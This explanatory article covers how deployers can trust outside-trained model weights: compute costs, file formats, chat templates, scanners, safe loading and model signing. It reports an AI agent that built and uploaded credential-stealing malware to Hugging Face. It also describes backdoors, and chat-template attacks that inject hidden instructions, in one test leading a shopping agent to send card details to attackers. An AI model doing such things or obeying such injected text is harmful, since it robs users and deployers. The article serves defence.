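# Using model weights trained by an outside party, and the checks needed to trust them

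## What does it mean to train a model in one place and run it in another?

A machine learning model is a formula containing numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer sets from examples. Training means setting these weights, and inference means putting a new input through the finished formula to get an output. Inference needs the formula and the weights but none of the training data, so one organisation (the trainer) can train a model and another (the deployer) can receive the weights and make predictions with them, with only some files passing between the two.

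*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as common for developers of generative AI to build on models that third parties trained. The deployer then has a complete copy of a model whose training it did not observe.

### A bank and its contractor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier, a model that sorts applications into "approve" and "refuse". The classifier takes the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. A version with three inputs and invented weights is small enough to work through by hand.

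Suppose the contractor uses logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The contractor delivers four numbers, the three weights and the constant. An applicant aged 35 earns $60,000 a year and asks to borrow $20,000.

| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
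| Loan requested (thousands of dollars) | 20 | −0.10 | −2.0 |
| Age (years) | 35 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Constant | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total (z) | | | 0.6 |

The bank turns the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. For z = 0.6 this gives 0.65, an estimated 65% chance that the applicant will repay. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, this applicant gets the loan. If the same person had asked for $30,000, the loan line would be −3.0, the total −0.4 and the probability 40%, and the bank would refuse. The bank can make these calculations without knowing how the contractor arrived at −0.10.

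The contractor finds the weights by correcting errors, starting with arbitrary weights and a file of past loans that shows whether each borrower repaid. For every record, it computes a prediction exactly as the bank does, subtracts the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Suppose the weights reach the values in the table partway through training, and the next record has the same figures as the applicant above, except that this borrower defaulted. The error is then 0.65 − 0 = 0.65. For logistic regression, the correction to each weight is the error times the input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.0001, the income weight drops by 0.0001 × 0.65 × 60, or about 0.004, to 0.036. After the same correction to the other three numbers, the formula gives this borrower a 57% chance of repaying, down from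 65%. The contractor goes through the file repeatedly until the errors stop shrinking.

### Why the work divides

Goldwasser and colleagues say a client might hand training to someone else because the provider has computing power or expertise that the client lacks. The bank's reason can only be expertise, because one pass over 100,000 past loans with a four-number model takes a few million arithmetic operations, which a laptop finishes in a moment. The bank is paying for someone who knows which inputs to use and how to clean the records.

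Large language models are another matter. Such a model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for what each token costs. To compute an output, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Working out how to correct every parameter takes about twice as much again, 4N. Training does both and generation only the first:

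- training ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- generation ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, has roughly 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and *UberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure for a model of this size. Generating one token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the training run takes as much computation as generating 45 trillion tokens. If the bank used the model to write a million 500-token replies a day, it would take almost 250 years to use as much computation as training did.

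The rule is rough and leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model is working on. Kaplan and colleagues treat this computation as small while the length stays well under twelve times the model's width, which means well under 49,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model with a typical width of 4,096. Counting conventions also differ. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations for training another model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This is about half the figure above, apparently because the paper counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. By its numbers, too, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one.

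Meta reports that training Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips would need more than 18 years to do the same training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a higher speed for its 8-billion-parameter model, 4,900 to 5,500 tokens per second on each GH200 chip, and at that rate an eight-chip server would still need 11 or 12 years to train on 15 trillion tokens. A deployer can run the finished model on one of those chips, but if it doubts the weights, it cannot simply repeat the training and compare.

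Trainers deliberately put extra computation into training so that deployers can run smaller models. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that a well-known formula for using a fixed training budget efficiently would train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, and that Meta used 75 times as many. The extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run, so the trainer pays for it once and every deployer saves money on each token.

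### Four arrangements, and what the deployer sees in each

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint government guidance whose publishers include NCSC New Zealand, covers organisations ranging from those that build everything in-house to those that supply only the training data and outsource the rest. Organisations use outside trainers in a few common arrangements.

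**Training to order.** This is the bank's arrangement. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg), an early study of hidden behaviour in outsourced models, defines it formally. The client sends the trainer a dataset and a description of the model (how many layers, how large, which functions between them) and gets back the weights. It keeps some labelled data to itself and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that data reaches a target. The target may come from the client's own knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or the contract. The client knows what data it sent, what design it asked for and what weights it got, but not whether the trainer used all of that data, or only that data, or what happened during the run.

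**Downloading published weights.** Here the deployer did not commission the training and takes the model as published. Meta's page for Llama 3 describes the training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data", and the licence supplies the model "as is", without warranties. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, observe that open-weight releases, which publish the weights but not the data, often reveal very little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Their own Swiss model, Apertus, is a fully open release that includes the weights, training code, data preparation scripts, evaluation suites and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A deployer can inspect far more of Apertus than of Llama 3, but it still did not observe the training run and lacks the means to repeat it.

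**Fine-tuning by a service.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. Suppose the bank wants a language model that answers customers in its own style. It sends sample conversations to a service, which starts from published weights and returns adjusted ones. The bank knows its own samples and perhaps the name of the starting model. Two parties have now trained the weights, and the bank has a contract with only one of them. By the rule above, one pass over 10 million tokens of samples takes about 1/1,500,000 of the compute used for the original training, so the bank could redo the fine-tuning but not the original training. Some services keep the adjusted weights and sell access to them, in which case the bank sees only the model's answers.

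The usual form of pooled training is federated learning. Several parties each train on their own records and send the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them into one shared model. A bank in such a pool sees its own records and the shared model, but not the other members' records.

### Three questions inside the word "trust"

When the bank asks whether it can trust the weights, it is asking several things at once.

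1. Are these the weights that the trainer released?
2. Did the trainer produce them in the way it states?
3. Will the model behave acceptably on every input?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The first question concerns only the file. Suppose someone with access to the bank's storage changes the loan weight from −0.10 to −0.01. The $30,000 application that scored 40% now scores 91%, and the contractor had no part in the change. The standard tools for detecting such changes are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If the contractor signs the hash of the weights, the bank can tell whether the file it loads is the one the contractor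 signed, but not whether the weights are good, since a dishonest contractor can sign bad weights.

Answering the second question, whether the model was trained as stated, requires a statement to check against. A client that buys only computing power can specify the data, code and settings itself, which gives "as stated" an exact meaning. A client that buys expertise leaves those choices to the trainer, so even complete evidence that the trainer followed its own procedure would not show that the procedure was good. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work. They also show that the statement has to cover the random numbers from which training usually begins. For certain kinds of model, a trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still plant hidden behaviour through its choice of those numbers alone.

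The bank ultimately cares about the third question, which is the hardest to answer by testing. With incomes up to $200,000, loans up to $100,000 (both in whole dollars) and ages from 18 to 80, the classifier can receive more than a trillion different applications. A test on 10,000 of them covers about one in a hundred million. This matters little if the classifier handles the untested applications the same way as the tested ones, but someone may have arranged for it to handle a few of them differently.

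That arrangement is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition, or the feature of the input that meets it, is called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would lower the model's performance and make its users suspicious. In Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example, the trigger lies in the last digits of the requested loan amount, and the contractor sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to enter to be approved. The four-number model above cannot contain such a backdoor, because asking for $7 more moves its total by 0.0007, whatever the digits are. A neural network, which chains many such weighted sums together with simple non-linear steps between them, can contain one. A contractor could easily justify delivering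 a neural network on grounds of accuracy.

Bad weights need no villain at the contractor's office, however. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists several routes for an attack, and they put the trainer in quite different positions:

- A malicious trainer plants the backdoor itself. Its signature is valid, and its account of the training may be false or merely incomplete.
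- A careless trainer collects data from web pages on which an attacker has placed poisoned text, or fine-tunes a model that someone else has already corrupted. Its signature is valid and its account of what it did may be entirely honest, so yes to the first two questions coexists with no to the third.
- A third party changes the weights in transfer or storage. The trainer did nothing wrong, and a check of the signature exposes the change, provided that the attacker has not also obtained the signing key.

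How far the bank can investigate the third question depends on its access to the model. Black-box access means seeing only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access means also seeing its weights and architecture. (Vassilev and colleagues use these terms for what an attacker knows. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person checking the model can see, which is the sense that matters to a deployer.) A deployer that holds the weights has white-box access. This helps a lot when the model has only four numbers, because anyone can see from the table that it favours higher incomes and smaller loans, but nobody can work out how a model with 8 billion numbers behaves just by reading them.

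## What files does the deployer receive, and how does it load and run them safely?

The contractor could e-mail the loan classifier's four weights, and the bank could type them into a spreadsheet. A language model, however, comes as a package of files, some of which are programs or can contain them. A deployer that loads the package carelessly can lose passwords or customer data before the model answers any questions, even if the weights are good.

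### The contents of a model package

Hugging Face is the largest public website, or hub, for sharing models. Each model there has its own folder, called a repository, which for a language model typically contains these files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Configuration (`config.json`) | The type of architecture, the number of layers, their width, the size of the vocabulary |
| Weights (`.safetensors`, `.bin` or `.gguf`) | Named arrays of numbers, called tensors |
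| Tokenizer (`tokenizer.json`) | The list of tokens with an ID number for each, and rules for cutting text into tokens |
| Chat template (`chat_template.jinja`, or a field in the tokenizer's configuration) | A small program that arranges a conversation into a single text |
| Model code (Python files), in some packages | The definition of an architecture that standard software lacks |
| Instructions (`README.md`, `requirements.txt`), in most packages | A description for users, and sometimes a list of further software to install |

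Someone other than the trainer may have assembled the package. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies behind the large models usually release weights at full precision, and that volunteers turn these into the compressed files that many people run. A deployer that downloads such a file relies on the volunteer as well as the trainer.

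### From files to an answer

Suppose the bank has downloaded a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer its customers. A program called an inference engine (llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM are common ones) loads the package and runs the model. Engines differ in the details, but the work goes roughly like this:

1. The engine reads the configuration and finds, for example, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.
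2. It builds the architecture, which is the chain of weighted sums with empty places where the weights will go. For common architectures the engine already has the code.
3. It compares the names and shapes of the tensors in the weight file with the empty places. One tensor holds a row of 4,096 numbers for each token, so its shape has to be 128,000 × 4,096. A wrong shape normally stops the loading. If a tensor is missing altogether, some libraries only print a warning and fill the place with random numbers, so the bank should read the warnings.
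4. It copies the weights into memory.
5. It converts the numbers to another precision if necessary. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number this model takes up 16 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 4 gigabytes.
6. When a customer writes, the engine runs the chat template. The template joins the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and the new message into one text, with markers that show who wrote what.
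7. The tokenizer cuts this text into tokens and replaces each one with its ID number.
8. In the forward pass, the engine looks up the row of numbers for each ID and sends these rows through all the layers. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the pass until the answer is complete.

The third step tests only whether the tensors fit. A loan weight of −0.01 passes it as easily as one of −0.10.

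The fifth step, quantization, compresses the weights, which changes the model slightly. A common 4-bit method gives a block of weights a shared step size and stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.02, the loan weight of −0.10 becomes exactly −5 steps, but an income weight of 0.036 is rounded to 2 steps, or 0.04. For an income of $60,000, the product rises from 2.16 to 2.4. Such errors partly cancel out in a large model, but a trainer can prepare weights whose hidden behaviour appears only after the rounding. The bank should therefore test the compressed version if it will use that version.

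### Why the same weights can give different outputs on different machines

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

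Real chips keep more digits than this, but a single weighted sum in a language model can have thousands of terms, and different chips divide these terms among their processors differently. A new software version or a change in the number of requests the engine is handling can also change the order of additions.

In the loan classifier, the resulting difference would matter only for an application almost exactly on the 50% line. A language model is more sensitive, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. If the two best tokens have scores of 14.2031 and 14.2030, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the two answers may have little in common after that point. This can happen even if the engine always picks the token with the highest score. (Many engines also pick tokens partly at random on purpose. A fixed starting point for the random numbers removes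 that source of variation but leaves the rounding.)

A deployer that compares its outputs with the trainer's published examples should therefore allow small differences in the scores, and one output sentence that differs from the examples is weak evidence of tampering. File hashes should match exactly, because an exact copy of the weights has the same hash on every machine.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

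The format of the weight file determines what else can happen during the fourth step.

Pickle is the standard way of saving objects in Python, the language of most machine learning software. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter, which rebuilds the saved object by carrying them out. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that one instruction fetches a named function from a Python library and another calls it. The function might assemble an array, but a malicious file can call one that runs a command on the operating system while the model is still loading.

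Small models carry this risk too. The contractor might well have built the loan classifier with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists pickle and two close relatives as that library's traditional ways of saving a model.

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has a weights-only mode that restricts what a pickle file can do. It accepts tensors and simple values and stops the file from importing other functions. Recent versions use this mode by default, but users can switch it off, and Pradhan and colleagues note that some legitimate publishers require their users to do so.

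Safetensors is a format that stores only tensors. The first eight bytes of the file give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the numbers. For the loan classifier, with four bytes per number, the header might list a tensor "weights" with three numbers in bytes 0 to 12 of the data and a tensor "constant" with one number in bytes 12 to 16. No part of the format can call a function. The loader also rejects any file whose declared tensors do not exactly fill the data section, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. For example, the classifier's file would not load if someone added a seventeenth byte to the data.

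GGUF puts the whole package into one file, which makes it convenient for running compressed models on ordinary computers. By Fogel and colleagues' count, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. A GGUF file starts with a header and a metadata table, which includes the tokenizer and chat template. A tensor table follows, then padding, then the weights. Düzgün explains that engines read the byte ranges listed in the tables and ignore everything after the last tensor. An attacker can therefore append a program to the file without affecting the model. The program does nothing until someone or something extracts and starts it.

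| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Instructions that rebuild an object | Tensors and a header describing them | Tensors, configuration, tokenizer and chat template |
| Can loading run code by design? | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No |
| Location of the chat template | Separate file | Separate file | Inside the file |
| Extra bytes at the end | Possible | The loader refuses the file | The engine ignores them |

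A file format that stores only data can still be dangerous if the data describes the model's architecture as well as its weights. Digregorio and colleagues examined tools advertised as secure that restore a complete model, including its architecture, from one file. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that describes the architecture in JSON, a plain text format. A Keras architecture can include custom layers containing Python code, which safe mode is meant to keep from running. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Safetensors avoids this particular problem by leaving out the architecture, so the deployer has to get the architecture from somewhere else.

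### Code that comes with the model

If the loading software does not include a model's architecture, the package can supply it as Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, runs this code only if the user turns on the option `trust_remote_code`. It then downloads the Python files from the model's repository and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Storing the weights as safetensors gives no protection here, because the code is in separate files.

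Few models need the option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Some of these models are well known, and the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Siddiq and colleagues also describe how an attacker could exploit the option, either by copying a harmless model, changing its code and publishing it as an improved version, or by taking over a respected publisher's account. After a takeover, the publisher's name and the download count are genuine, and a deployer that automatically fetches the latest version gets the malicious one.

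In November 2026 the security company JFrog described an attack of the first kind, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. The configuration pointed the loader to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` switched on would have run a program that collects access keys and passwords from the machine. The program would have started before the loader read any weights.

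The package could do the same thing in two other ways. Two pickle files held a copy of the program, and the chat template was written to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, blocks the pickle files, and the sandbox blocks the template. An engine that runs templates without a sandbox has no protection against the template.

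JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the package. The agent, ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test run set off the program, which sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published a second model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victims.

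The program sent out the stolen data by saving it as new files in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Many companies let their servers connect to Hugging Face to download models, and a firewall rule that allows all traffic to the site would also have let the stolen data out.

An attacker does not need to exploit loader options if users will run a script supplied with the model. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and told users to start the model with an included script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated that number, so a high download count is weak evidence that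 a model is safe.

### Templates that add text the user never sees

A chat template can do harm without escaping a sandbox. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language whose conditions and loops let them treat system prompts, questions and answers differently. A condition can also test what the customer wrote, so a template can change the text sent to the model when a message meets that condition. The customer sees only the message and the reply, not the text the model receives.

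Fogel and colleagues built a backdoor from this. Call the original template T, the conversation m, the trigger phrase t and the attacker's hidden instruction p. The altered template T′ works as follows:

- T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains t
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before even the deployer's own system prompt, and text in that position strongly influences a model's output. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can have hundreds, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

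Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger, on 500 questions per combination. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when both the trigger and the altered template were present, but changed by less than 2 percentage points on average with only one of them. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become "a medical doctor"; the correct answer was a priest.

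In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated their evaluations with three of the models on four inference engines, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine runs the template before the model receives any text. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that also uses the template, on chat models that classify text.

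An ordinary accuracy test would miss such a backdoor unless the test questions happened to contain the trigger. A filter that checks customers' messages would miss it too, because the harmful instruction is not in the message.

The damage can be greater when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a web browser. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template that was triggered by the words on a card payment form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attackers' server and then completed the purchase normally. That is a small sample, and results were mixed in a larger test on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. The attack succeeded in 69% and 61% of cases with two models and in 19% with a third. The third model reasons at length before acting, and in most of the cases where the attack failed, it either focused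 on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

Criminals have since used the technique. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two actors. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

The first actor had published two models with a Windows program appended after the last tensor. On the day of the scan, the actor changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that extracts the program from the model file and starts it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that the program can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Chatting with the model is not enough to infect the computer, because the user has to copy the command and run it.

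The second actor's three models targeted agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with enough autonomy could then have infected the machine without any action by the machine's owner.

The models had been downloaded 2,807 times when Hugging Face removed them on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. The number of victims is unknown and could be much smaller, since one person can download a file several times and many downloaders may never have run the command.

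Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this rate is not an estimate of how common malicious models are, because the scan looked only for suspicious templates and appended data in models that were still online. It could not count the 13 repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, and it did not test for hidden behaviour in the weights. The safetensors format would have prevented the first actor from appending a program, but a safetensors model also has a chat template, stored in a separate file, which an attacker can alter in the same way.

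### What file scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, and deployers can run their own. Most scanners for pickle files read the instructions without running them and check each function against a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Others load the file in isolation and record the system calls made during loading.

A list of forbidden functions is always incomplete because Python has many ways of doing the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with a file that passed a widely used scanner by reaching a forbidden function through a permitted library. Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files they had made by adding attack code to harmless models, and on 3,000 popular models they assumed were harmless.

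| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Loads only permitted contents | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records system calls | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every attack but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so its warnings barely help a deployer distinguish malicious models from harmless ones. PickleScan's two zeros partly reflect the choice of test files. Pradhan and colleagues designed the attacks to evade scanners, and for the harmless set they chose only models that Hugging Face's scanners, including its own version of PickleScan, had not flagged. PickleScan does better on some older attacks. It caught all five examples of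 one well-known trick, but only 7 of 57 files in another collection.

Weights-only mode stopped all 2,000 files that used two of the three methods. The 961 files that got past it all used the third, in which the victim first installs a Python package that replaces a part of Python the mode trusts. A deployer that installs an attacker's package has already let the attacker's code onto its machine, so this result is mainly a reason to be careful with packages.

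Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few samples to Hugging Face. None of its five scanners flagged the sample with the replaced Python component, and only one flagged the others.

Scanners have missed malicious files outside the laboratory too. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose pickle files contained an error partway through. PickleScan stopped at the error and reported nothing dangerous, but loading either file would have run the malicious instructions before reaching the error. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

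Scanners check other parts of the package less thoroughly. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on repositories with custom code, and none flagged anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mainly examine saved model files. Fogel and colleagues' altered templates passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. A scanner warning is a good reason to reject or investigate a model, but a clean result is little evidence that the template or the code is safe.

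### A safe loading procedure

The default settings of current software already block several of these attacks. A careful deployer can do the rest as follows.

1. Download one fixed version from the original publisher, record the hash of every file and check the publisher's signature if there is one. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise deployers to list a missing signature as an open risk, as Help Net Security reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

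2. Choose safetensors. A deployer that needs GGUF can make the file itself from the publisher's safetensors weights, which removes the volunteer from the chain. If it has to use someone else's GGUF file, it can look for data after the last tensor with Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, which can also rebuild the file without the extra data. If only a pickle file exists, the deployer can load it on an isolated machine in weights-only mode and save the tensors as safetensors. For the loan classifier, the bank could simply ask for the four numbers in a text file and write the formula itself.

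3. Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model does not load without it, someone has to read the Python files first, and the deployer should keep using the exact version that this person read. The same caution applies to start scripts and to the packages listed in `requirements.txt`.

4. Review the chat template. The quickest check is to compare it with the template in the original publisher's repository and account for every difference. The reviewer should look for fixed sentences that read like instructions and for conditions that depend on the wording of a message. Printing the complete text that the model receives in a few sample conversations exposes an instruction that the template always adds, but a triggered one stays invisible until someone types the trigger, so the reviewer has to read the template as well.

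5. Run the model for the first time on an isolated machine or in a disposable virtual machine, with no network connection, no passwords or access keys and no customer data. JFrog's credential stealer would have found nothing worth taking there and no way to send it. Hub operators need this precaution as much as banks do. Elastic recounts how a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own production machines in July 2026, after which the intruder collected credentials and moved on to other systems. During the first run, the deployer should log every attempt to open a connection or to read files outside the model's folder, since running a model from local files requires neither. It can also save the token scores for a few fixed inputs and compare later installations against them, with an allowance for rounding.

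## How can the deployer know where the weights came from?

The loading procedure protects the bank's computers from a malicious package, but the bank does not know who made the weights or what they started from. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a guide by Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, the guide tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of who made a model, from what, and how it reached the deployer.

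The guide gives a reason for this order: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Suppose the bank downloads a copy of a well-known model that a stranger has altered. The original developer ran its safety tests on different weights, so the bank can learn little from them about its copy. The bank's own tests might not reveal the change either, since fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools NVIDIA released in December for testing models against a list of risks it had drawn up with Microsoft. Those test results also apply only to the files tested.

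### How model signing works

Google (2023) proposed protecting models with Sigstore, a signing service for ordinary software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) presented a finished tool from developers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) then turned the tool's signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

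Suppose the fine-tuning service sends the bank its adjusted language model. With OMS and Sigstore, the two sides do the following:

1. The service computes a hash of every file in the package, including the tokenizer and the chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. To do this, an employee logs in with the company's e-mail account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that address for ten minutes. The tool signs with the key and then throws it away.
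4. The tool enters the signature in Sigstore's public log and saves the manifest, signature and certificate in one small file, `model.sig`, which travels with the model.
5. Before loading anything, the bank hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

A trainer that prefers to manage its own keys can use an ordinary key pair or a self-signed certificate. OpenSSF lists both as alternatives to Sigstore, with the same hashing scheme and file format.

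The hashes detect even a one-byte change to the loan classifier. Its safetensors file stores the loan weight of −0.10 as four bytes, CD CC CC BD in hexadecimal. If someone changes the last byte to BC, the weight becomes −0.025, and the $30,000 application that scored 40% now scores 86%. The file has the same length as before and loads normally, but its hash no longer matches the manifest. An attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature.

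A swapped chat template leaves the weights untouched. With invented hashes, shortened to six characters, the bank's comparison might look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file received |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 7b20c4 | 7b20c4 |
| `model.safetensors` | a41f09 | a41f09 |
| `tokenizer.json` | 58de13 | 58de13 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | c96a72 | 1f83b5 |

A deployer that hashed only the weights would accept this package. The bank should also refuse any file that the manifest does not list, since an attacker could add a Python file and change nothing else.

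A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so a change to either changes the file's hash. The trainer's signature does not cover a GGUF file that someone else has converted. If the bank converts the verified files itself, it can sign the resulting GGUF file, and its servers can check that signature each time they load the model.

The public log lets a trainer find signatures that someone else made in its name. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single top hash remains, which depends on every entry. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a billion entries by supplying about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one. Anyone who has kept an earlier top hash can check that the operator has since added entries without removing or changing any. A thief who signs with a trainer's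 hijacked account therefore leaves a public trace, but someone has to monitor the log to find it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names NVIDIA's model catalogue NGC and Google's Kaggle as hubs that have integrated OMS. HiddenLayer describes the same two as "actively adopting" it, which suggests that coverage was still growing. IBM announced in October 2025 that it signs its Granite 4.0 models. Many models on Hugging Face are still unsigned. For those, the bank has only the hub's assurance that the files came from the publisher.

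### What a valid signature leaves open

By checking a signature, the bank learns only that the files are the ones a certain key or account signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes further and describes signing as a way to confirm that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

Anyone can sign a model, so the bank has to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it. If the bank copies the expected identity from the page where it found the model, and an impostor wrote that page, the impostor's model will pass. The contract with the trainer is a better source for it.

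Weights with the expected signature can still come from a dishonest trainer, or from a thief who has the trainer's key or e-mail password. The signature on an old version of the model with a known fault also stays valid, so an attacker can offer the bank last year's files as new.

An account name can also pass to a new owner. A Hugging Face model's address consists of an account name and a model name. If a publisher deletes its account, someone else may be able to register the account name and put different files at the old address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models listed under abandoned account names. The team registered those names and uploaded models that opened a connection back to the researchers. When it deployed the models through the two cloud services,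 it gained access to the environments running them.

Software that fetches a model by name would not detect such a swap. A deployer could detect it by checking the files against hashes recorded from the version it examined, or by checking for the original publisher's signature. The signature is less useful if the identity behind it has also lapsed, because someone who buys a defunct company's expired domain can receive its email and may then be able to sign as its staff.

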